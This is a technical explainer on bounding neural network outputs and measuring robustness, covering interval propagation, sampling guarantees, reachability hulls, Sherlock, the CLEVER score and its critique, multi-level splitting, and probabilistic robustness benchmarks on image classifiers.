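Verification gives an outer estimate of the range by proving that no allowed change to the input can move the output beyond certain limits. The interval between these limits may be wider than the true range, but never narrower. Interval bound propagation is a simple way to compute it, by bounding the values of every unit in a network, layer by layer.

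Suppose an input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ feeds two units, and the network outputs their difference:

$$g(x) = \max(x+1, 0) - \max(x, 0)$$

One unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the other from 0 to 1, so interval propagation puts the output between $-1$ and $2$. The true range is only 0 to 1. Interval propagation treats the units as if they could take any combination of values in their ranges, but here both depend on the same $x$ and rise together. This overestimation can build up over many layers.

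### What random draws guarantee

Suppose we draw $N$ independent changes from a fixed distribution, and the resulting outputs have a continuous distribution, so that ties never occur. One more draw makes $N+1$ values, and each is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. The new value therefore falls outside the range of the others with probability

$$\frac{2}{N+1}$$

After 10,000 draws, this probability is about 0.02%. It can be lower but not higher if ties can occur, as in networks whose scores are exactly zero over whole regions.

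That figure is an average over many repetitions of the experiment. A separate guarantee gives a confidence level for the observed maximum. Let $q$ be the value that only 1% of draws would exceed. The probability that all $N$ draws are at or below $q$ is $0.99^N$, which first falls below 5% at $N = 299$. So after 299 draws, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of further draws would exceed the observed maximum. Lowering 1% to 0.1% requires 2,995 draws. Being 95% confident that at most 1% of further draws would fall outside the observed range, either above the maximum or below the minimum, requires 473.

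These numbers hold for any model with any number of inputs. They limit how often a draw would exceed the observed maximum but not by how much, so they don't bound the worst case. For example, an output might be 100 in a region that each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting, and 0 everywhere else. There is then a 99.97% chance that 299 draws all give 0. If they do, it is correct that at most 1% of draws would exceed 0, but the true maximum is 100.

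### A linear score with 3,072 inputs

The gap can be large even for a simple linear model. If the model's weight vector $w$ has length 1, adding $\delta$ to a CIFAR-10 image changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. Among changes $\delta$ of length 1, the score rises most when $\delta = w$ and falls most when $\delta = -w$, so the change in score ranges from $-1$ to $1$.

As in the flat-boundary calculation for CIFAR-10, $w^\top \delta$ is close to normally distributed when the direction is random, with a standard deviation of about 1/55, or 0.018. The largest of 10,000 normal draws averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.07 here, so the random draws reach about 7% of the true maximum. A million draws would reach about 9%, and the chance that a single draw reaches half the maximum is less than 1 in $10^{190}$.

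The gradient of this score is $w$ everywhere, so one gradient step of length 1 reaches the maximum, and an equal step in the opposite direction reaches the minimum. The 10,000 random draws give an inner estimate of about $-0.07$ to $0.07$, one fourteenth of the true width. The guarantee still holds because the next random draw has only a 0.02% chance of falling outside that interval.

On a curved network, gradient steps can end at a local maximum, so their result is only an inner estimate too.

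### Pushing random points outwards

Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, combine random draws with gradient steps to estimate which states a robot could reach from an uncertain starting point under uncertain forces. With several outputs, the range is a set of points, and they estimate its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. With one output, the hull of the sampled points is the interval from the lowest to the highest value.

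Their basic method, RandUP, draws random inputs, computes the outputs and takes the hull. The adversarial version then pushes the points outwards:

1. It computes the centre $c$ of the hull and the covariance matrix of the outputs, which records how widely they spread in each direction.
2. It moves each input by gradient ascent to increase $(y-c)^\top Q\,(y-c)$, where $y$ is the output for that input and $Q$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix.
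3. It projects each input back into the allowed set.
4. It computes the new outputs, adds them to the old ones and takes the hull of them all.

Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated. The matrix $Q$ prevents an output with a naturally large spread from dominating the search. With a single output, the quantity in step 2 is the squared distance from the centre, divided by the variance. Points above the centre therefore move up and points below it move down, so one run searches for both ends of the range. On the linear score above, one update with a step size of 1 would take a typical random point more than 99.9% of the way to one end.

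Lew and Pavone prove that the hull of independent random draws converges with probability 1 to the hull of the true set, provided every part of the true set has some chance of receiving a draw. They prove this for the basic method, but it also holds for the adversarial version. That version keeps all the random points and adds only reachable ones, so its hull always lies between the random hull and the true one.

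The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The linear score meets the theorem's condition, so enough random draws would raise the 7% to nearly 100%, but this would take more draws than anyone could run.

Lew and Pavone measured the gains on small systems, comparing the methods by the share of the true set's volume that each hull covered. On linear systems with three or four dimensions, a single gradient step covered much more than random draws alone. They also tested a network that had learned the motion of a point with two position and two velocity coordinates. Over 100 setups, the adversarial method consistently covered more than random draws, though coverage fell for both as the predictions extended further ahead. Volume is a demanding measure, since a hull that spans 90% of the width in each of four dimensions covers only about 66% of the volume.

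The gradient steps also take far longer. For the learned network, 1,000 adversarial samples took 648 milliseconds on a laptop, against 9 for 1,000 random samples and 120 for 10,000. At the rate of the larger random run, one could draw about 54,000 random samples in the time taken by the adversarial run. The code was not optimised, but comparing the methods at equal time would be fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of points. The extra draws might close much of the gap in four dimensions but would barely help in 3,072.

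Taking more gradient steps did not always help either. On a spacecraft model with 13 state variables, 100 points and one step covered nearly as much volume as larger numbers of points and steps. Further steps gathered the points at the edge of the reachable set, but their hull may not grow if they bunch together there.

### Padding the hull

A hull built from samples can miss part of the true set, which is a problem if a robot must avoid an obstacle. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, therefore extend the RandUP hull by a distance $\varepsilon$ in every direction. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance between outputs, not the limit on an attack.)

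Their guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that the output never moves by more than $L$ times the distance the input moves. It also assumes that the edge of the output set comes from the edge of the input set. One can then cover the edge of the input set with $D$ small balls of radius $\varepsilon/2L$. If every ball receives a draw, every edge point is within $\varepsilon/L$ of a sampled input, so its output is within $\varepsilon$ of a sampled output. After $M$ draws, the padded hull contains the whole true set with probability at least

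$$1 - D\,(1-\Lambda)^M$$

where $\Lambda$ is the smallest chance that a draw lands within $\varepsilon/2L$ of any given edge point.

For a small network that controls a system with two state variables, Lew and colleagues calculate that 1,400 draws from the edge of a rectangle are enough for a padding of 0.02 and a probability of at least $1 - 10^{-4}$, with $L = 1$. These numbers are consistent with a rectangle of perimeter 2. Its edge can be covered by 100 balls of radius 0.01, and each draw has at least a 1% chance of landing in any given ball. The chance that at least one ball contains no draws is therefore at most $100 \times 0.99^{1400}$, or about 0.008%.

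The padded hull therefore contains the full range of predictions with a stated probability, provided $L$ is correct. Lew and colleagues point out that without some limit on how fast the output can change, some problems need arbitrarily many draws. If $L$ is estimated by sampling, it may be too small, which would make the padding too thin.

High dimensions are a further obstacle, since covering all changes of length 1 to a CIFAR-10 image would take more than $10^{6000}$ balls of radius 0.01. If $L$ is known, it gives a simpler outer estimate without any draws, because a change of length at most $r$ moves the output by at most $Lr$. For the linear score this estimate is exactly $-1$ to $1$, but for a deep network the estimate can be very wide.

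Lew and colleagues found that, in two dimensions, the padded hull was tighter than the sets from ReachLP, a formal method with guaranteed outer bounds. ReachLP's sets were wider even after it split the starting rectangle into 16 pieces, and they widened further over a longer horizon. To measure the errors, they used the unpadded hull of a million random draws as the truth. That hull is itself an inner estimate, though probably a very good one with only two inputs.

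### Simulated annealing

*A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, by Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only black-box access. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum.

To look for the lowest output, the algorithm adds normal noise to the current input $x$ and gets a proposal $x'$. If any coordinate leaves its allowed interval, the algorithm reflects it back inside, so with limits of 0 and 1 a proposal of 1.2 becomes 0.8. It then accepts the move with probability

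$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-(g(x')-g(x))/T}\right)$$

The search always accepts a proposal with a lower output. The temperature $T$ controls how readily it accepts a higher one. It accepts a rise of 0.5 61% of the time at $T = 1$ but only 0.7% of the time at $T = 0.1$. The temperature falls over time, so the search explores widely at first and settles later. The algorithm keeps the lowest value found, even if the search ends at a higher one. Running it on $-g$ gives the maximum.

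Random search like Square Attack's would reject every move that worsens the objective. Simulated annealing accepts some of these moves, so it can get from one local optimum to another, but it uses queries on moves that lead to no improvement.

Rojas and colleagues prove that the search converges to the true minimum as the number of steps approaches infinity, but they give no rate for a finite run. They discuss geometric cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a constant factor at each stage, and note that the classical guarantees for simulated annealing apply to much slower logarithmic schedules. A normally distributed proposal has some chance of landing anywhere in the allowed box, so plain random sampling would converge in the same limit. The convergence result therefore gives little reason to trust a run of practical length on an image classifier.

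Their experiments used networks with two or three inputs, trained to imitate functions with many local minima. For the Ackley function, whose minimum is 0, the search settled near 0. But the network only approximated the function, with a mean absolute error of about 1, so its own minimum may not have been 0, and a result near 0 doesn't establish that the search found it. Evaluating the network on a grid would have been a better check, since about 640,000 points would cover the Ackley test square at a spacing of 0.01.

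### A search that ends in a proof

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain both estimates with one procedure, Sherlock. It works on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. To find the maximum, Sherlock starts at a sampled point and takes gradient steps until the output stops increasing, at a value $u$. A solver then searches for any allowed input with an output of at least $u + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance.

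If the solver finds such an input, the climb resumes from there. If it proves that none exists, the true maximum lies between $u$ and $u + \tau$. The value $u$ is an inner estimate because a known input attains it, and $u + \tau$ is a proven outer estimate. The starting point affects how long the search takes but not whether the bound is valid. Each new round begins at least $\tau$ higher, so the procedure must eventually stop.

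The solver handles a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The network is linear once we know which ReLUs are active. The program therefore has a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU, which records whether it is active, and linear constraints that tie this variable to the ReLU's output. Each added ReLU can double the number of on-off combinations, so the solving time can grow exponentially.

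In one test, Dutta and colleagues used an MNIST digit classifier with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. They allowed changes to a 5-by-10-pixel block in the top left corner of an image of a 5. The score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, and no other score exceeded 5.71. The margin is therefore at least 3.91 for every allowed change, which proves that the set contains no adversarial example. The true minimum margin may be higher, since the lowest score for "5" and the highest competing score may occur at different inputs. This set was an easy test because the block covers only 50 of the 784 pixels and may miss most of the digit.

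Sherlock's limits depended on a network's inputs and weights as well as its number of units. It solved a network of 1,500 units with two inputs in under ten minutes. On random networks with ten inputs and 250 hidden units, it finished 99 of 100 within 20 minutes when only 5% of the weights were nonzero, but none when half were nonzero.

### Bounds on a distribution

A range can be wide because of one very unlikely input. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, by Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), addresses a different question: if the input follows a stated random distribution, how likely is the output to stay at or below a given value $y$? Their method puts guaranteed limits on this probability for every $y$:

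$$\underline{F}(y) \leq P(g(X) \leq y) \leq \overline{F}(y)$$

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions with flat sides and is linear within each one. The method finds these regions, keeps the part of each where the output is at most $y$, and adds up the probability of those parts. The result is exact if the input density is piecewise polynomial with finitely many pieces. Otherwise, the method bounds the density above and below with simpler functions. If the network has other types of unit, the method bounds it above and below with two ReLU networks.

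Kofnov and colleagues compared the bounds with estimates from 100 million random draws, on small networks with at most three random inputs. In one set of tests on iris flowers, with one random input, the upper and lower bounds were on average about 0.01 apart. The estimates fell outside the bounds at an average of 1,093 of the 8,000 points checked. With so many draws, the standard error is at most 0.00005, so chance alone pushes estimates only very slightly outside the bounds, mostly where the bounds nearly touch.

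Even an exact distribution can be a poor guide to the range. For the linear score, a random change of length 1 almost never raises the score by more than 0.1, but the largest possible increase is 1. Kofnov and colleagues' method also produces an outer estimate of the range, because it uses interval propagation to decide which output values to examine.

### Reporting the two estimates together

A report should give the inner and outer estimates side by side, with the output, the perturbation set and the method behind each. For example, one could write, "For all changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, the lowest margin that PGD found with 100 steps and 20 restarts was 0.8, and a verifier proved that the margin cannot fall below $-0.3$." The true minimum then lies between $-0.3$ and $0.8$, and neither method gives any reason to think it is more likely to be at the midpoint, 0.25.

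For the margin, only the lower ends decide whether an adversarial example exists. These hypothetical results show the possible conclusions:

| Lowest margin found | Proven lower limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No adversarial example exists in the set |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | Undecided |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | An adversarial example exists |

On a test set, the share of inputs in the top row is the proven lower limit on robust accuracy, and adding the share of undecided inputs gives the measured upper limit. More computation can shrink the undecided group through a stronger attack, which lowers the upper limit, or a tighter proof, which raises the lower limit.

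When several methods are used, the best inner estimate runs from the lowest value that any of them found to the highest, because the classifier actually produces each of these values. The best outer estimate is the overlap of all the proven intervals, since every proven limit holds. The padded hull is not a proof in the same sense, so it should be reported with its probability and Lipschitz constant. A guarantee from random draws describes future draws rather than the ends of the range, so it should be reported separately, with the distribution and the number of draws.

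Comparing the two estimates can also reveal errors. If an attack finds a value outside the outer estimate, at least one estimate is wrong. The attack may have used an input outside the perturbation set, the verifier may have a bug, or the Lipschitz constant may be too small.

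## Estimating sensitivity and the probability of a changed prediction

The range of an output shows how far a prediction can move, but not how steeply the prediction responds to a change in the input or how often a random change alters it. A classifier can do badly on one of these last two measures and well on the other.

### Steep responses and frequent errors

Take two classifiers with a single input, and draw the change $\delta$ uniformly from $-1$ to 1. Their margins are

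$$m_A(\delta) = \min(0.4,\; 1000\,|\delta - 0.5| - 0.1), \qquad m_B(\delta) = 0.1 - 0.25\,\delta$$

Classifier A's margin is flat at 0.4 except for a very narrow notch at $\delta = 0.5$, where it drops to $-0.1$ with a slope of 1,000. Classifier B's margin declines gently everywhere. At its steepest point, A's margin is 4,000 times as steep as B's, but A errs on only 1 in 10,000 random changes, while B errs on 30%.

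If the notch in A stopped at 0.1, the slope would still be 1,000 but no change would cause an error. So a steep slope shows only that the margin could fall quickly.

### From slope to safe radius

The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which an output changes with the input in a neighbourhood of that input. For a smooth function $g$ on a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, it equals the largest gradient norm in the ball, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain in their survey of the subject:

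$$L = \max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g(x')\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The gradient has to be measured in the norm dual to the one used for the change. For Euclidean changes this is the Euclidean norm ($p = q = 2$), and for $\ell_\infty$ changes it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Let $g$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class. A change $\delta$ inside the ball can lower $g$ by at most $L\|\delta\|_p$, so

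$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L\,\|\delta\|_p$$

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is less than $g(x)/L$. Since $L$ covers only the ball, the safe radius is

$$\min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\; R\right)$$

With more than two classes, one computes this for each wrong class and takes the smallest result.

For the linear classifier with three inputs, the margin is 0.4 and the absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the safe radius under $\ell_\infty$ is $0.4/3.5$, or 0.114. This is exactly the smallest change that brings the margin to zero, because the slope of a linear function is the same everywhere. For other classifiers, the safe radius can depend heavily on the size of the ball. For classifier A with $R = 1$, it is only 0.0004, although the nearest error is almost 0.5 away. With $R = 0.4$, the ball no longer contains the notch, so the slope is zero and the safe radius rises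 to 0.4.

Computing $L$ exactly is hard for a deep network. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a proven upper limit, but it is often much larger than $L$. The small network from the discussion of output ranges, $\max(x+1,0) - \max(x,0)$, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product for its layers is 2. Errors in the layers' constants also multiply. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work had listed the constant of the sigmoid, a common activation function, as 1 when it is 1/4. Over ten sigmoid layers, that mistake alone would make the limit about a million times too large.

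An upper bound on $L$ gives a radius that is too small but safe. Sampling gradients and keeping the largest can only underestimate $L$, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct this underestimate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Their score, called CLEVER, estimates the safe radius for one image and one wrong class as follows:

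1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of $g$ at each point and keep the largest norm.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of $L$.
5. Divide $g(x)$ by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$:

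$$G(y) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^c\right) \quad \text{for } y < a$$

No batch maximum can exceed the endpoint $a$. If the fit gives $a = 10$, $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, half of the batch maxima lie below 9.17 and 99% lie below 9.90. With $g(x) = 2$, dividing by the median maximum would give a safe radius of 0.218, while dividing by the endpoint gives 0.2.

The choice of distribution comes from a theorem that if suitably rescaled maxima of independent draws converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution must be one of three types. The reverse Weibull is the type with a finite upper endpoint, which fits a bounded gradient, but a bounded quantity can also lead to one of the other types. The gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so its maxima have no smooth tail to extrapolate, however large the batches.

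Weng and colleagues therefore checked the fits with a standard goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level. On every network, at least 93% of the fits passed, and on most networks nearly all did. The curve therefore describes the observed maxima well, but the score depends on the curve's endpoint, which lies beyond them.

CLEVER also mostly measures slopes much further from the image than the region that matters for whether these attacks succeed. In thousands of dimensions, almost all uniform draws from the ball land near its surface, about 5 from the image. The attacks in these tests succeeded on ImageNet photographs with perturbations of average length below 1.

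### Comparing the score with attacks

An attack that succeeds at length 0.6 proves that the true distance to an error is at most 0.6. A valid safe radius can't exceed that distance, so the score is certainly wrong for any image where it is greater than the attack length. The table shows results for 100 ImageNet images with randomly chosen wrong classes and Euclidean distance, using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change.

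| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack length | Images with score above attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

Weng and colleagues point out that the overshoot on Inception-v3 was fairly small. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no score on these three networks exceeded the attack length, but the scores were less informative because their averages were several times smaller than the attack lengths.

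The smaller networks gave worse results. In 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target class, even the average Euclidean score was above the average attack length. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the score averaged 0.599 and the attack length 0.262. Anyone relying on that score would have thought the classifier safe at more than twice the distance at which it typically failed.

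CLEVER is also fairly slow to compute. One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on a 2017 graphics card, so 500 batches take about 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score, though all the batches could miss the same steep region.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Gradient masking can make the score fail completely. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, places a staircase in front of an ordinary network:

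$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

This staircase function rounds each input value up to the next of $c$ levels. With $c = 255$, the rounding hardly changes an image stored with 8 bits per value, so the network remains as vulnerable as before. But the function is flat almost everywhere, so all the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER treats the classifier as constant.

CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function doesn't have because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the assumption. If the ramps are narrow enough, though, random points almost never land on one. A full CLEVER run on a CIFAR-10 image draws 512,000 points with 3,072 values each. If the ramps cover a trillionth of each step, the chance that even one of those values lies on a ramp is about 0.16%.

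Numerical rounding can have the same effect without any deliberate defence, as when a sigmoid unit saturates and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The user then gets a high score without any warning. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score is a tool for designers, who know what their network does to its input. Because $h(x)$ is close to $x$, a designer can apply the staircase when computing the output but treat it as the identity when computing the gradient. They add that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities, and that its random points are likely to fall outside small regions where the gradients are misleading.

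They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet network, using 100 ImageNet images and two transformations that block gradients. With random wrong classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with images reduced from 8 to 3 bits per channel, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. The transformations therefore no longer produced falsely high scores.

This answers the staircase example but only part of the objection. Goodfellow had already granted that users who know about the problem can work around it, and he was concerned about those who don't. The workaround is also inexact because it treats the transformation as the identity. Reducing a channel to 3 bits turns a brightness of 31 into 0 and leaves 32 at 32, so a change of one level can become a change of 32. The workaround ignores these jumps, so the transformed classifier may have errors closer to the input than its score suggests.

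Weng and colleagues also propose a version of CLEVER that uses curvature. It computes the gradient at the image exactly and samples only the rate at which the gradient changes. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the easiest wrong class as the target, this version raised the average score from 0.024 to 0.026, compared with an attack length of 0.101. With random wrong classes as targets, it lowered the average from 0.049 to 0.036. Neither version was consistently better, and sampling can underestimate both the largest curvature and the largest slope.

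### The cost of counting rare errors

The probability of an error under random noise needs no gradients. One draws $N$ changes from a chosen distribution and divides the number of errors by $N$. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of this estimate relative to $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

A relative error of 10% requires $pN = 100$, or about 100 observed errors. If $p$ is one in a million, that takes 100 million draws per image. Each tenfold drop in $p$ multiplies the number of draws needed by ten.

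In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) needed about an hour for 5 million draws on a network with 2 million parameters. At that speed, 100 million draws would take about 20 hours for one image. Fewer draws may produce no errors, in which case the result is only an upper limit on the probability of an error.

### Multi-level splitting

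Webb and colleagues avoid this cost by breaking one rare event into a chain of common ones. An input has to pass through small positive margins before its margin falls below zero, as long as the margin changes continuously. If $t_1 > t_2 > \dots > t_K = 0$ are thresholds, then

$$P(m \le 0) = P(m \le t_1) \times P(m \le t_2 \mid m \le t_1) \times \dots \times P(m \le 0 \mid m \le t_{K-1})$$

Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, chooses the thresholds as it runs:

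1. Draw 10,000 changes from the noise distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set the threshold so that the worst 10% of the changes, those with the lowest margins, are at or below it.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, and accept only steps that keep the margin at or below the threshold. (For uniform noise, a step must also stay in the allowed region. For other distributions, an acceptance rule makes improbable changes rarer.)
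5. Return to step 2 with the moved copies. Once at least 10% have margins at or below zero, use that share as the last factor, and multiply all the factors.

Step 4 uses a Markov chain, like the sampling attacks described earlier, and it spreads the copies out so that they are not duplicates of a few survivors.

Suppose the boundary is flat and the margin is $5 - z$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw, so that an error requires a draw above 5. The thresholds are about 3.72, 2.67, 1.91, 1.28, 0.74 and 0.25. Each keeps 10% of the changes kept by the previous one. About 29% of the changes with margins below 0.25 are errors, so the estimated probability of an error is $0.1^6 \times 0.29$, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

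With 1,000 moves per copy, each threshold requires about 10 million evaluations of the network, so this example requires about 60 million. If the moves made the copies fully independent, the relative error would be about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 350 million draws for a relative error of 10%. The reduction in evaluations is modest here but grows quickly as errors become rarer. Estimating a probability of $10^{-20}$ requires 20 thresholds and about 200 million evaluations, whereas plain sampling would need $10^{22}$.

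### Accuracy and failures of splitting

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that an error was possible in 172 of 500 cases and impossible in the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per case missed the errors in 8 of the 172 cases, and took about 3 minutes per case, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting.

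Splitting and plain sampling agreed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the network with 2 million parameters wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to count. Splitting took between five and fifteen minutes per estimate on the large network. The higher-dimensional CIFAR-10 images needed more moves per copy than the MNIST images because the copies spread out more slowly. Keeping a quarter or half of the changes at each threshold instead of 10% introduced some bias unless the copies also made more moves.

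This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy for extremely small probabilities, where plain sampling can't check the result. Thirty repeated runs gave nearly identical estimates, but repeated runs can share an error, as when several Markov chains all miss the same region. The method also requires the margin to fall gradually on the way to a misclassification. In classifier A, nearly all changes have a margin of exactly 0.4, so the thresholds can't guide the search towards the notch. If the notch were a million times narrower, splitting would do little better than chance.

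If there are no errors, the thresholds approach a positive margin and the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum (about $10^{-109}$ in one experiment) and report zero. A reported zero does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

In the same experiment, an MNIST network was trained for provable robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes of at most 0.1. Over 50 test images, the typical error probability under uniform noise of up to 0.2 fell during training, but under noise of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds. Improvement at one noise strength therefore doesn't guarantee improvement at a larger one.

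Webb and colleagues recommend their measure for perturbations that arise by chance. They write that against a capable attacker, the distance to the closest error may matter more than how common errors are.

### Training for rare errors or for the worst case

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the prediction stays correct when a change to the input is drawn from a stated distribution. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets and found that training against attacks mostly improved this probability more than training on random noise did.

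The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correct when uniform noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.03, 0.08 or 0.12. The AutoAttack column shows robust accuracy as a share of all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
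|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Worst noise draws (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 87.75% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 97.74% | 94.55% | 25 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 95.46% | 160 |

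CVaR training draws several noisy copies of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. AT-PR runs PGD from several starts and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. AT-PR did slightly better under noise than PGD training but took more than five times as long.

Training on adversarial examples improved both kinds of robustness, while networks trained on noise had no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The CVaR network had 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

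Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally produces probabilistic robustness as well, and they suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But their noise figures exclude images that the network misclassifies before noise is added, because they argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is reasonable, but it means the figures don't reflect the 11-point drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training caused.

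Multiplying the noise figure by clean accuracy gives the probability that a random test image is classified correctly both with and without noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this probability is 92.6% for ordinary training, 93.3% for noise training and 83.5% for PGD training. At 0.08, noise training still leads PGD training by 85.6% to 82.1%. PGD training is clearly ahead only at 0.12, with 79.5% against 66.4%. For a camera with mild sensor noise and no adversary, noise training would therefore be the best choice among these three networks, and it is ten times as fast as PGD training.

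Noise training also generalised better. At a noise level of 0.03, robustness was 4.83 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 11.4 points for PGD training. These gaps probably count all images, since a network that scores 99.63% on the test set can't score 11.4 points higher on the training set.

### Changing the noise distribution

The probability of error depends on the noise distribution, and small probabilities are especially sensitive to it. In the flat-boundary example, the boundary is five standard deviations from the input, and errors occur once in 3.5 million draws. If the noise is 25% stronger, the boundary is only four standard deviations away, and errors are about 110 times as common. Estimating the probability to within 10% is therefore of little use to an engineer who knows the noise level only to within 25%.

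The true Lipschitz constant does not depend on the distribution CLEVER samples from, because it is a maximum over the ball. The distribution affects only how likely CLEVER is to find the steepest points.

Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with normal noise and with Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. At the 0.12 setting, the ordinary network stayed correct 47.07% of the time under uniform noise, 30.60% under normal noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. The PGD-trained network stayed correct 94.85%, 91.54% and 91.29% of the time, and did better than the noise-trained networks on this measure under all three.

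Normal and Laplace noise would be expected to agree closely near a flat boundary, as they did. All three distributions change each pixel value independently. The effect on the margin is a weighted sum of thousands of these changes, which is close to normal whatever the distribution of each one. The standard deviation therefore matters much more than the shape, and the uniform noise was probably weaker just because its standard deviation was smaller. This would also explain why training on normal noise gave 85.32% under uniform noise at 0.12, compared with 70.48% from training on uniform noise.

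These comparisons are therefore a narrow test. Real disturbances such as blur, shadows or a dirty lens change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects on the margin may not average out.

### Searching for an unfavourable distribution

When the distribution is unknown, one can ask for the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set of distributions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define this as

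$$\inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} \; P_{\delta \sim \omega}\big(\text{the answer for } x + \delta \text{ is correct}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions the assessor allows, all confined to the perturbation set. The result is never higher than the robustness under any one distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. It is also never lower than worst-case robustness, and the two are equal if $\mathcal{P}$ includes distributions that always produce one particular change. The choice of $\mathcal{P}$ therefore decides whether the measure describes noise or an attack.

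Wang and colleagues search over mixtures of normal distributions. Their estimator draws a small, coarse pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to image size, and squeezes it into the allowed range. A small network sets the means, spreads and weights of the mixture. Gradient steps on the training images adjust this network so that the resulting noise lowers the margin. They then fix the distribution, draw fresh noise for the test images, and count how often the classifier's prediction stays correct.

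The mixture can be the same for every image or depend on the image's class, its content or both. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the version that depends on both, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255. The results include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Learned noise | PGD, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 3.10% |
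| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 5.80% |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25% | 94.20% | 81.32% | 6.94% |
| VGG-16 | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% | 0.49% |

The noise distribution changes the networks' robustness ranking as well as the figures. ResNet-18 is the most robust of the four networks under uniform and normal noise but only third under learned noise. A developer choosing between them would need to know which kind of noise to expect.

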